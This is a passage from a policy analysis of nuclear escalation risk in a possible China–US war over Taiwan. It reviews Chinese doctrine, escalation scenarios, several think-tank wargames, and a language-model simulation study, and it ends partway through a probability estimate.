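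Early warning would let China fire before incoming warheads arrived. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour, so Chinese leaders could have about 25 minutes to decide whether to fire. Being able to fire on warning is useful for a country with hundreds of missiles in fixed silos, but it also makes a mistaken launch possible.

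On balance, having nuclear forces that are harder to destroy should make China less likely to use them out of fear of losing them. It also gives the United States much less reason to attempt a damage-limiting strike, an attack on China's nuclear forces meant to reduce retaliation. But a Chinese leader who is confident that the United States would not dare to use nuclear weapons may be more willing to start a conventional war. The build-up could therefore raise the chance of war while lowering the chance that a given war becomes nuclear.

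In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) doubts that China is racing for parity. He argues that the size of its arsenal has depended on which country its leaders see as the main enemy, first the Soviet Union and now the United States. This would explain why the arsenal has grown even if China's plans for when to use it have not changed.

### Whether no first use would hold

In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated that it would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Its practice has mostly been consistent with that pledge. China stores its warheads separately from its missiles, which leaves it poorly placed to strike first without warning. Under Chinese doctrine, its forces would raise their alert level only under nuclear threat and fire only after a nuclear attack.

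There are reasons to doubt China's pledge of no first use, however. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks China's nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. It also thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb, for theatre weapons such as the DF-26 missile. China might want these to answer a small American strike with a small one of its own, since it would not need them to threaten American cities. Such a response would be consistent with no first use.

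Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that American policy was driving much of China's nuclear buildup. They wrote that Chinese strategists believed the United States had become more willing to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, and wanted forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. If so, each government is preparing for the other to use nuclear weapons first.

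China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first probably makes first use somewhat less likely. The promise has shaped how China trains its nuclear forces and how it stores and commands its weapons, and officers without plans for first use would have to improvise them during a war. It would restrain China least if the Communist Party's survival were at stake, because a government that expected to fall would care little about having broken its word.

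### A failing invasion

In the most familiar scenario for Chinese first use of nuclear weapons, China's army is stranded on Taiwan's beaches and running out of supplies. The navy has lost most of its transports, and Xi Jinping fears that defeat would remove him, and perhaps the Party, from power. He might then use nuclear weapons against American bases or aircraft carriers, hoping to frighten the United States into leaving the war.

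Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke set out the theory in 1994: a leader who expects to lose power after a defeat has little reason to accept one, and may prefer a desperate gamble even if it is terrible for the country. Let keeping power be worth 1 to the leader, losing it 0, and a nuclear exchange −k. If he accepts defeat, he keeps power with probability s. If he escalates, the enemy backs down with probability q and otherwise retaliates. He gambles if

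q − (1 − q) × k > s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has a 10 per cent chance of keeping power after a defeat and a 25 per cent chance of making the enemy back down by using nuclear weapons. He should gamble only if k is below 0.2, meaning that he considers a nuclear exchange hardly worse than losing office. If his chance of keeping power after a defeat rises to 25 per cent, he should not gamble, however little he fears retaliation.

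The theory therefore requires a leader with almost nothing left to lose, and Xi might not be one. Hein Goemans found in *War and Punishment* (2000) that the leaders most tempted to gamble ran partly repressive regimes, where even a moderate defeat could mean exile, prison or death. Highly repressive governments could usually survive a moderate defeat, and China is more like these. When China's invasion of Vietnam went badly in 1979, the government declared that it had taught Vietnam a lesson and withdrew. A failure over Taiwan would be much harder to disguise, but the Party controls the press and could blame the generals.

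Nuclear weapons would also do little for Chinese soldiers who had landed on the beach and needed ships and ammunition. Strikes on Taiwan would kill people whom Beijing calls its own citizens and ruin the island it was trying to gain. Strikes on American forces would help the invasion more, but only if the United States then gave up, and it might fight harder after losing thousands of soldiers to a nuclear attack.

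Whether China uses nuclear weapons would depend heavily on American war aims. If Washington demanded only that China withdraw its troops, Xi could accept and still have a government to run. He would have almost no reason to accept defeat if American officials talked of overthrowing the Party or recognising Taiwan's independence. Washington therefore has a reason to offer a losing China tolerable terms, however unpopular they would be after heavy American losses.

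### Conventional strikes that threaten nuclear forces

China could also move towards nuclear use while its invasion was going well. To protect its ships and bases, the United States would want to destroy Chinese missiles, radars, submarines and command posts, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. Specialists call this overlap "entanglement".

The DF-26 missile is the clearest example of how China mixes its conventional and nuclear forces. It can carry either kind of warhead about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to hit the American bases on Guam. China has about 300 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them, and at least one brigade reportedly trains for both conventional and nuclear missions. An American commander who bombed DF-26s to save an aircraft carrier might not know that they had destroyed part of China's nuclear arsenal.

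In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that a conventional American campaign could do real damage to China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would probably assume the worst about the damage, because they would be at war and would have lost some of their radars and communications. They could reasonably suspect that the United States was disarming them with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. Limited nuclear use might then look like the least bad option, despite their peacetime pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

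For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read Chinese military writings and interviewed experts in China. Most of the experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, so they expected leaders on both sides to avoid starting one. China's doctrine contained plans for retaliation but no clear plans for limited first use. Cunningham and Fravel found this only partly reassuring, because people who are sure that a war will stay conventional may take risks they would otherwise avoid and miss signs that the other side is alarmed. American experts worried more about stumbling into nuclear use but were more confident that it could stay limited. If leaders in both countries acted on these beliefs, an American president might try a small nuclear strike and a Chinese leader might treat it as the start of an unlimited war.

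The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Talmadge describes the pressures that a war would create, while Cunningham and Fravel describe what Chinese experts think in peacetime. Experts who have never felt those pressures could easily be wrong about how their leaders would react. Interviews are also limited as evidence, because Chinese experts know the official policy and have little to gain by contradicting it to foreigners.

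Both studies also predate the new silos, which China began building in 2020. The silo fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, so a campaign near the coast could now do less to disarm China, which weakens Talmadge's argument. But China has many more DF-26 launchers than the 18 it had in 2018, so conventional and nuclear missiles are now mixed on a much larger scale. And if the Pentagon is right about low-yield warheads, China is acquiring the means for limited nuclear use that it lacked when Cunningham and Fravel wrote.

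Two attacks in 2025 show that a conventional strike on nuclear-capable forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. In May, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Ukrainian drones also damaged several Russian bombers that can carry nuclear missiles, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But neither attack came close to disarming its target, and the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted only days, while a war over Taiwan could involve months of such strikes.

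The United States could lower the risk by not attacking China's inland missile bases and missile submarines. Some DF-26s would then be able to keep firing at American ships, and commanders would probably resist this restriction more strongly as they lost more ships.

### A warning shot

A government could explode one nuclear weapon over empty ocean to frighten its enemy without killing many people. China might do this if its invasion stalled, to show Washington that it cared more about Taiwan than the United States did and would go further. The United States might do it if Taiwan was about to fall. A demonstration would break the taboo on nuclear use, but it would also give the other side time to think before anything worse happened.

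A nuclear explosion at sea might also fail to persuade anyone. It would show that a government is willing to take risks, but choosing an empty target would show that it is still holding back. The enemy could decide to keep fighting, or it could expect a real attack and strike first. China would also have given up the diplomatic value of its no-first-use policy without destroying any enemy forces.

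China could send the same message with less drastic steps than a nuclear demonstration. It could move warheads out of storage, load them onto missiles in view of satellites, or test an unarmed missile in the Pacific. Chinese doctrine already treats a raised alert as a way to deter a nuclear attack. China would probably take these steps before any demonstration, but loading warheads as a warning would be dangerous because it looks much the same as loading them to fire.

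### A burst high above the battlefield

A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) that could knock out electronics without directly killing anyone. China might use one to blind American ships, aircraft and bases in the western Pacific just before a landing, or to rescue a landing that was failing. Some Chinese planners might hope that Washington would not treat it as a nuclear attack deserving a nuclear reply.

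China would find it hard to use an electromagnetic pulse against Taiwan's defenders without also hitting its own forces and cities. The pulse can reach everything in line of sight of the explosion, which for a burst at height h means a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. A burst at 100 kilometres could affect places up to about 1,100 kilometres away, and one at 30 kilometres would reach more than 600. Taiwan is 130 kilometres from the mainland, so a burst nearby would also expose China's fleet, its coastal air bases and cities such as Xiamen and Fuzhou. Exploding the weapon far enough east to spare them would also spare most of the forces defending Taiwan.

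The attacker could not count on the result either, because militaries protect some of their equipment and nobody has tested a large pulse against modern ships and networks in battle. China would also have to launch a nuclear-armed missile towards American forces, who could not know it was meant to explode in space until it did. A burst over the United States would be far more dangerous to China, since it would harm the whole country but leave American submarines able to retaliate.

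### American first use to stop a landing

The United States could use nuclear weapons first if a Chinese landing was succeeding and American conventional missiles were running out. During the 1958 crisis over Kinmen, before China had nuclear weapons, American commanders planned nuclear strikes on Chinese air bases, though President Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons.

An invasion fleet crowded around a few beaches and ports would be a tempting target for a US nuclear strike. The United States has about 25 submarine warheads with yields of roughly 8 kilotons each and bombs with yields as low as 0.3 kilotons. It is also developing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. In 2023, a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy appointed by Congress warned that the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons if it lacked the conventional forces to fight China and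 Russia at once.

Ships can spread out, though, and those close to shore would be near Taiwanese soldiers and civilians. Hitting the ports the fleet sailed from would mean a nuclear attack on the Chinese mainland. China could retaliate with nuclear strikes on Guam or the American bases in Japan, and the Japanese government might refuse in advance to let the United States use those bases. Using low-yield warheads wouldn't necessarily keep the exchange small. The same submarines fire the same type of missile with much more powerful warheads, and Chinese satellites that detected a launch could not tell which kind of warhead the missile carried.

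A president who won't say whether he would send ships to defend Taiwan also seems unlikely to risk American cities for it. American first use seems more plausible later in a war, after China had sunk a carrier with thousands of sailors aboard. By then the president would have American deaths to answer for, and might no longer think of the war as being about Taiwan.

Specialists disagree about how much the United States should rely on nuclear threats. In *Project Atom 2025*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Williams, Albertson and colleagues each wrote a strategy for managing escalation with China. They agree on what the two governments want and on the importance of deterrence, but differ on how useful nuclear weapons are for deterring China and for controlling a war. Some contributors had earlier taken different sides in American nuclear debates. Matthew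 Costlow had argued against the United States promising not to use nuclear weapons first, while Adam Mount had argued against building new types of nuclear weapon.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Beijing would believe a US threat to use low-yield nuclear weapons. If it did, a few of these weapons in the region could cheaply deter China from invading or from using its own. Otherwise, they would add little to deterrence and could make Chinese leaders quicker to assume that an attack was nuclear. Stronger conventional forces avoid this problem, but they cost far more and take years to build.

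### False alarms and accidents

Nuclear war could also start without anyone choosing it. China is developing what it calls an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the battalion may have been conventional, and that drills like this don't prove a change of policy.

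A false alarm of a nuclear attack is harder to dismiss during a war. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and he had good reason to doubt it because the two countries were at peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than true. If a war raised that chance to one in 1,000, an alarm would be about as likely to be true as false.

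China wants to detect launches with satellites and confirm them with ground radars, as the United States and Russia do. This second check should catch most errors. In a war over Taiwan, however, American forces might be jamming or bombing those radars. A missing confirmation could then mean that the alarm was false or that the radar had been disabled.

American crews could mistake a conventional DF-26 headed for Guam for a nuclear one, because the missile looks the same in flight with either warhead. But the United States would have little reason to fire back before it landed, since a strike on Guam could not destroy American submarines at sea. China would be under more pressure to act on an uncertain warning, at least until its own forces were safer.

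An accident is also more likely once warheads leave storage. China keeps most of them in a central mountain complex and a few regional depots, and in a crisis its crews would have to move them by road and rail and fit them to missiles. The crews have little practice handling many warheads at once. If a conventional bomb hit a convoy carrying them, Beijing could mistake the strike for a deliberate attack on its nuclear forces.

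Better communication would help, but there is little of it. According to Korda, the Pentagon found in 2025 that Beijing was not interested in an agreement to notify each other of missile launches. At their meeting in November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. This is some progress, but it does not yet help an officer who has 25 minutes to judge an alarm.

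### Whether AI could find hidden missiles and submarines

Second-strike forces survive mostly by hiding, and AI could make hiding harder. It can search satellite images and radar data for missile launchers much faster than people can, and it might detect faint traces of a submarine in data from many ocean sensors. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and computing were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

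Finding most of China's mobile missiles would not be enough. Suppose that China had 100 of them and that the United States could find and destroy each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, the chance would be only 37 per cent. The attack would also have to deal with the silos and submarines within minutes, before China could fire. The main danger to China is a weakness shared by every launcher, such as a signal they all give off, because the chances would then no longer be independent and one discovery could expose them all.

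No public evidence shows that any country can do this today, but much of the relevant work is secret, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in an open field of research. Kristensen and Korda report that analysts assume AI inside nuclear command systems mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than with decisions to launch.

Fear of such a breakthrough could do harm before it happened. If Beijing believed that American AI would soon be able to track its launchers, it might build more missiles, keep more of them ready to fire and delegate more authority to local commanders. It would also have more reason to see the AI race as a threat to its survival, because if China fell far behind in AI, it would depend on a reliable second strike to deter the United States.

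## What nuclear wargames over Taiwan found

In the most extensive nuclear wargames about Taiwan, players usually turned to nuclear weapons when they believed they were losing the conventional war. Seven of the 15 teams playing China used them to destroy targets, and three games ended in a general nuclear war with hundreds of millions dead. Other exercises had different results, partly because their designers began the war at a different point or decided in advance who would use nuclear weapons. These games are good evidence of how informed people reason about nuclear use, but they are not a reliable way to estimate its likelihood.

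### Fifteen games set in 2028

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) describes 15 games that all began with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), ran them with Matthew Cancian of the US Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They added nuclear weapons to a wargame they had already used to study a conventional invasion. The US Department of Defense paid for the research, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*.

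The 85 players came from the armed forces, government, universities and think tanks, and about a third had held senior posts. They formed Chinese, American and Japanese teams and acted as the region's military commanders. Each turn covered three and a half days. When one side attacked an air base or hunted a submarine, the organisers looked up the result in probability tables based on operations research, the mathematical study of military operations. They mostly used Department of Defense software to estimate the effects of nuclear explosions.

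A team that wanted to use nuclear weapons had to ask its national leaders, played by the organisers. The organisers approved every request because they wanted to see what would happen next, but they didn't tell the players they would do so. A real president or party leader could refuse, which is one reason the number of games with nuclear use can't be read as a probability.

Teams could offer a ceasefire at the end of each turn. The standard terms were a Chinese surrender, a phased Chinese withdrawal with all prisoners returned, a Chinese enclave on Taiwan, or an American withdrawal. The phased withdrawal and the enclave gave the loser a way to save face. After a phased withdrawal, for instance, Beijing could claim that it had only meant to punish Taiwan.

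The organisers varied which targets on the Chinese mainland American forces could strike (any, only those that were clearly not nuclear, or none) and whether China had low-yield weapons or a force better able to survive an attack. In both versions, China had about 840 warheads and the United States had about 1,550. China would have to add warheads much faster than it did in 2025 to reach 840 by 2028.

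### From the landing to the nuclear decision

A typical game began well for China. By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had lost about 270 aircraft and 20 ships, often including two aircraft carriers. Chinese troops had a foothold on Taiwan but depended on landing ships to keep bringing supplies. American submarines and bombers, along with Taiwanese missile crews on shore, sank more of these ships every week.

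Between the third and fifth weeks, China's remaining ships could no longer carry enough to supply the troops ashore, let alone bring reinforcements. China had not captured a working port or airfield, and units that ran short were unable to keep attacking. The China team could accept a bad settlement, fight on and probably lose its army, or ask to use nuclear weapons.

Twelve of the 15 China teams reached this crisis. Five accepted a phased withdrawal. The other seven gambled on nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, using them to destroy targets between 12 and 36 days after the invasion began. They mostly discussed how the conventional war was going and what defeat would do to the Communist Party. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers might be filmed being taken prisoner, and censors could not easily hide the footage.

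Six of the seven teams aimed their first destructive strike at Taiwan, usually at army units some distance behind the front line. A salvo destroyed 18 of Taiwan's 120 battalions on average, about as many as Taiwan had already lost in conventional fighting. This badly weakened the defence but did not win the war. The organisers estimated that a salvo also killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians. The seventh team fired about 50 warheads at an American carrier group. It needed so many because neither country has nuclear missiles that can home in on a moving ship.

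The choice of Taiwan as a target is one of the less convincing results. Only about a quarter of the people playing China were China specialists, and most of the specialists thought Chinese leaders would find it abhorrent to use nuclear weapons on people they call compatriots. But *Adapting US strategy to account for China's transformation* (Shullman, Culver and colleagues, 2024) points out that China may not think its no-first-use pledge covers its own soil. During the Cold War, it planned to use nuclear weapons against Soviet troops if they invaded China. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether its planners would apply the same reasoning to Taiwan.

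### How the games ended

| Outcome | Games | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Phased Chinese withdrawal | 5 | none in three; only high-altitude bursts or a test in two |
| Chinese enclave on Taiwan | 5 | China first in three, the United States first in one, none in one |
| General nuclear war | 3 | China first in all three |
| Return to the pre-war position | 1 | China first, then a limited American reply |
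| No settlement | 1 | none |

The labels mainly describe which side held which territory on Taiwan, so they understate how terrible one game was. That game ended with a Chinese enclave, after an American attack killed at least 10 million people in China and China's retaliation caused several million American casualties.

The count of seven China teams is also too low, because it leaves out two teams that set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) but never used nuclear weapons to destroy targets. One opened the war with a pulse over Taiwan and later carried out a nuclear test. The other set off a pulse over the Pacific, which made a squadron of American bombers turn back. With these two included, nine China teams used a nuclear weapon first. The United States used one first in another game, so 10 of the 15 games had at least one nuclear explosion.

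Cancian and his co-authors use the larger count themselves when they ask whether low-yield weapons make first use more likely. China used nuclear weapons first in four of the seven games in which it had low-yield weapons, and in five of the eight in which it did not. Having them made no visible difference to whether a team used nuclear weapons first, but teams that had them almost always chose them for the first strike.

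None of the electromagnetic pulses helped China much. The United States answered one with a pulse of its own and another with conventional missiles, and it ignored a third. The conventional war continued in all these games. These responses give some support to the idea that Washington might treat a pulse as less than a full nuclear attack.

### Why American superiority did not deter

The China teams knew that the United States had more nuclear weapons and could do China terrible damage. They used nuclear weapons anyway, because they expected the United States would not begin an all-out nuclear exchange as long as China could hit back. It made no difference to them whether 300 or 1,000 American warheads might land on China.

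They had some grounds for this confidence. Few Chinese missiles were ready to fire at the start of a game, so an early American strike could have destroyed most of the arsenal. The survivors could still have destroyed 10 to 30 American cities. No American team thought that losing those cities was better than continuing an uncertain conventional war. Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, concludes that a country needs enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, and that having more than its enemy adds little. (This is Matthew Cancian, who wrote the article alone.)

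Two American teams nevertheless tried a large damage-limiting strike on China's nuclear forces. One did so on the eighth day because its early losses had convinced its players that they were losing, although the organisers thought the team's position was normal and expected it to recover. The team fired more than a thousand warheads, hoping that China would give up rather than invite an attack on its cities. China instead fired back with its surviving missiles, used 35 low-yield weapons against Taiwan's army and demanded an enclave. The Americans refused, but accepted the demand after China hit Honolulu.

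The other team was retaliating after China used nuclear weapons against every air base in Japan and many military targets on Taiwan. The Americans fired submarine-launched missiles at Chinese silos, warhead stores and command centres. China then hit Alaska and Hawaii, and the United States again accepted an enclave. In both games the US strike destroyed much of China's arsenal, but the surviving mobile missiles were enough to force a settlement.

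A third American attack on China's nuclear forces ended even worse, in general nuclear war, though it does not appear alongside these two in the main findings. The attack followed Chinese strikes on Taiwanese troops. China retaliated against American nuclear forces, and the United States then attacked Chinese cities.

### The limited reply that worked

One American team answered Chinese nuclear use with a small nuclear attack and got a ceasefire. On the 31st day, China fired three high-yield warheads at Taiwanese troops, destroying them and five of its own battalions. The Americans responded with eight to ten lower-yield weapons (accounts differ on the number) against the Chinese army on Taiwan. Almost nothing remained of the landing force, so China could not save the invasion by firing again.

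The China team nearly fired again, and settled only after the Americans promised not to recognise Taiwan as independent. With that promise, the United States gave up nothing it had held before the war, and China got a concession it could point to after a disastrous month.

Cancian and his co-authors recommend that the United States prepare plans for this kind of attack because the alternatives did worse. The comparison is reasonable, but they have only one example, and the weapons exploded on the island that the United States was defending. The game had no separate Taiwanese team, so nobody represented a government in Taipei that might have objected, or surrendered after the first Chinese strike.

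Two American teams did not retaliate with nuclear weapons and accepted an enclave. One agreed at once, while the other fought on until Japan, afraid of being next, pressed for a settlement. China's gamble succeeded in three of the seven games, counting the one in which China survived an American damage-limiting strike. In three others, the gamble led to general nuclear war.

According to the summary of results, the United States answered with attacks on Chinese cities in all three of those wars, but in the game-by-game record, China struck American cities first in one of them. In that game, after China sank the carrier group, the United States attacked Chinese early-warning sites with conventional weapons. China issued an ultimatum with a 24-hour deadline and struck when it got no reply. Only two of the games, then, are evidence that American attacks on cities lead to general nuclear war.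 The third suggests that conventional attacks on early-warning sites can be dangerous too.

### Conventional strikes on the mainland

The CSIS–MIT games give little support to Caitlin Talmadge's warning that conventional American attacks could push China towards nuclear use. American forces sank missile submarines, destroyed nuclear warheads while attacking conventional missiles, and hit command centres that served both kinds of force. One American team deliberately attacked every Chinese nuclear weapon it could reach, as well as China's leaders. No China team seriously considered a nuclear response to these attacks, because each believed it could still retaliate later.

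Chinese nuclear use showed no clear link to the rules on mainland strikes either. China used nuclear weapons destructively and first in two of the six games where American forces could strike anything on the mainland, three of the four with the intermediate rule, and two of the five where they could strike nothing there. Fifteen games are too few to prove that mainland strikes are safe, but if allowing them made Chinese nuclear use much more likely, the effect would probably have been visible.

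The games were a weak test of Talmadge's argument, though. The organisers tracked the readiness of China's missiles with coloured pieces on a board, so the China players presumably had a good idea of what they had left. Real leaders might not, and would then have much more reason to panic.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports a counter-example in *Avoiding the Brink* (2023). In one of two exercises it ran in the summer of 2022, the China team hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon in reply to American attacks on the mainland. Shullman and colleagues warn that strikes on bases that also protect China's leaders could seem to confirm Beijing's long-held suspicion that Washington wants to overthrow the Communist Party.

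On this evidence, Cancian and his co-authors go a little too far in advising American planners to accept more risk in attacking the mainland. The case for attacking ports and airfields is stronger than the case for attacking radars, command centres and leaders, where China's uncertainty would matter most.

### Exercises with other starting points

CNAS designed its first pair of exercises to isolate the effect of China's nuclear build-up. China had about 700 warheads in the 2027 exercise and over 1,000 in the 2030 one. Both China teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out, but neither saw much use for an early nuclear attack while its conventional forces were strong. China struck Guam only in the 2030 exercise, which is compatible with the idea that a larger arsenal makes limited nuclear use more tempting. However, a single pair of games can't separate the effect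 of the arsenal from the habits of the players.

In both exercises, each side doubted that the other would carry out its nuclear threats. The American players trusted in their larger arsenal, while the Chinese players thought the United States would not answer a limited strike with a nuclear weapon. If real governments thought the same way, each might defy the other's threats, believing they were bluffs.

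CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) set its wargames in the second month of the war. Its designers scripted a Chinese nuclear strike on several American military targets, once with China slightly ahead and once with China slightly behind, then let the players respond for two or three turns. CNAS concluded that the two sides might go on exchanging limited nuclear strikes without a general nuclear war, partly because much of the fighting would be at sea or on islands rather than in the middle of Europe. Because the designers scripted the first strike, these exercises can't show whether China would launch one.

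Shullman and colleagues ran a one-day exercise for the Atlantic Council, another think tank, set in the middle of an invasion in 2032. They split the American team into five groups, from the National Security Council to the regional military commands, and gave allies and other countries their own teams. They concluded that a failed invasion with no way to claim victory could end Xi's rule even if the Party survived, and that he might use nuclear weapons to prevent it. Japan and South Korea, with their conventional forces weakened, might also press Washington to make nuclear threats when it wanted to de-escalate. In the CSIS–MIT games, by contrast, once China had used nuclear weapons, several Japan teams threatened to close their bases unless Washington found a way out.

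The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held an exercise called Azure Dragon in October 2025. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports that the 15 players began three weeks into an invasion set in 2030. In the scenario, about 20,000 Chinese troops were ashore near Taichung, Beijing had already withdrawn its no-first-use pledge, and American forces had less than 40 per cent of the fuel and munitions they needed in some categories.

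China increased its force on the island to 60,000 troops in the first turn, while the United States moved nuclear-capable aircraft to South Korea and Japan. China then threatened Guam and any ally that hosted such aircraft. In the third turn, its troops broke out of the beachhead. American submarines and aircraft put the Chinese navy out of action, but by then China was using captured airfields. In the fourth and last turn, with munitions and jet fuel almost gone, the Americans attacked Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, with nuclear bombs and cruise missiles. The China team said afterwards that it would have fought on, and might have exploded nuclear weapons over air bases in the continental United States.

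| Exercise | Setting | Design | First nuclear user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancian and co-authors | 2028, from the landing | 15 games | China in nine, the United States in one, nobody in five | from Chinese withdrawal to general nuclear war |
| CNAS, 2023 | 2027 and 2030 | two exercises with different Chinese arsenals | China, in 2030 | a low-yield strike on Guam |
| CNAS, 2024 | second month of a long war | two exercises | China, by script | limited exchanges could continue |
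| Shullman and colleagues | 2032, mid-invasion | one day, three moves | China | strong pressure from allies over how to respond |
| Keay and Peters | 2030, third week | one game, four turns | the United States, in the last turn | China ready to fight on |

Keay and Peters present their result as a challenge to the theory of gambling for resurrection, because the Americans used nuclear weapons as a military tool when their government's survival was not in doubt. But the Americans used them only when they were losing and had few other weapons left. After the game, every player agreed that first use could be justified if their side faced imminent conventional defeat. The CSIS–MIT games went similarly. The biggest difference was which country was losing, and much of that difference came from the designers' assumptions about supplies and whether China could capture working airfields.

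Keay and Peters also conclude that nuclear war could stay limited, but their game can't support this because it ended in the same turn as the first nuclear attack. They themselves write that another turn would have brought a large-scale nuclear exchange.

### What a language model can add

Heritage then had GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, replay the war, playing both sides. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a theory of escalation and material from Azure Dragon. The model ran each of four scenarios 100 times, with random changes to conditions such as alliance strength, munitions supply and the leaders' willingness to take risks.

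In the baseline scenario, China won 32 per cent of the runs and the United States 21 per cent. Another 24 per cent ended in negotiation, 21 per cent in stalemate and 2 per cent in catastrophic escalation. China used nuclear weapons first in about 15 per cent of runs and the United States in about 5 per cent. When Keay and Peters gave the United States more theatre nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in the region), American victories rose to 35 per cent, Chinese victories fell to 19 per cent, and Chinese first use fell to about 10 per cent.

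Some of these differences could be noise. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 15 and 10 per cent in more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of the report's arithmetic is also imprecise. It calls an American victory "roughly 50 percent less likely" than a Chinese one in the baseline, but 21 is about a third less than 32. It also gives a figure of 13.7 per cent for a scenario that supposedly had 100 runs, which could only produce whole percentages.

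The main problem with the percentages is that they describe what GPT-5.1 writes when given these instructions, and nobody can check them against real nuclear wars. The model learned about nuclear strategy from human writing, and its instructions added the researchers' own theory and the record of one game that America lost. Running it 10,000 times would fix the noise, but if it tends to write stories in which strong threats work, the extra runs would repeat that tendency. Using one model for both sides also removes much of the danger of misunderstanding, since the same model writes both the threat and the enemy's interpretation of it.

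Simulations like this can still help find sequences of events that a small group of players might miss. They can also show how far a conclusion depends on a particular assumption, at least within the model. Keay and Peters hope to use them in this way, alongside human judgement. An obvious next check is to repeat the runs with other models and with instructions written by someone who disagrees with Heritage.

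Even taken at face value, the results cast doubt on one of Heritage's own ideas. In another scenario, the United States used nuclear weapons early against the Chinese landing force and won about a quarter of the runs. That was some four percentage points more than in the baseline, but general nuclear war became about twelve points more common. In the last scenario, China struck Guam first, and the United States sometimes did best by holding back its nuclear weapons and continuing the conventional war.

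### More theatre weapons or better terms

Keay and Peters want the United States to build more theatre nuclear weapons and place some in the region. They suggest bombs and cruise missiles for stealth aircraft, and intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They also want planners to consider using these weapons first, perhaps against Chinese troops on the beaches. The best evidence for their view from a game with human players comes from Azure Dragon, where Chinese threats led the American players to decide against a nuclear attack on the beachhead. American theatre weapons might restrain Beijing in the same way that China's restrained those players.

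Matthew Cancian replies that no American team in his games lacked a nuclear weapon it wanted. The one successful limited nuclear response needed about ten warheads, which the United States already has. He expects a larger arsenal to take money from conventional forces, tempt a future president to use nuclear weapons first, and give China another reason to build more. He would spend the money on submarines, bombers and anti-ship missiles, and prepare terms that a losing China could accept.

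Neither side has really tested its main claim. The CSIS–MIT team varied China's arsenal but gave the United States the same one in all 15 games, so it can't know what a larger American theatre force would have done. Azure Dragon was a single game, and only the language-model study compared different American arsenals. The evidence for diplomacy has a similar gap, because the CSIS–MIT teams could offer the same standard ceasefire terms in every game. The organisers' belief in generous terms rests on what China teams said and on the five that withdrew when they had the chance.

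The dispute also depends on who would be winning. If American forces can destroy the landing fleet within a few weeks, Washington's main problem is getting a nuclear-armed loser to accept defeat, and good terms matter more than extra warheads. If American forces run out of missiles first, nuclear weapons start to look like a substitute. A larger stock of conventional missiles helps in both cases, which makes it a better first purchase than new nuclear weapons. Heritage, CNAS and Cancian all recommend one. Preparing ceasefire terms costs almost nothing, but a government that admitted doing so would face accusations of planning to give in.

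### From games to a probability

Cancian and his co-authors decline to estimate the chance of nuclear use. Their games probably exaggerate it, because they told players to judge nuclear weapons by their military value and approved every request to use them. They think political leaders would restrain commanders more often than push them on. But a leader could also use nuclear weapons for political reasons when no commander wanted to, so the games might instead understate the chance.

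McGuire and Ottinger do give a number. They put the chance of nuclear war at 5 per cent if China and the United States fight over Taiwan, and multiply it by the chance of such a fight:

37% (invasion within ten years) × 50% (the United States joins in) × 5% (nuclear war) = 0.9%

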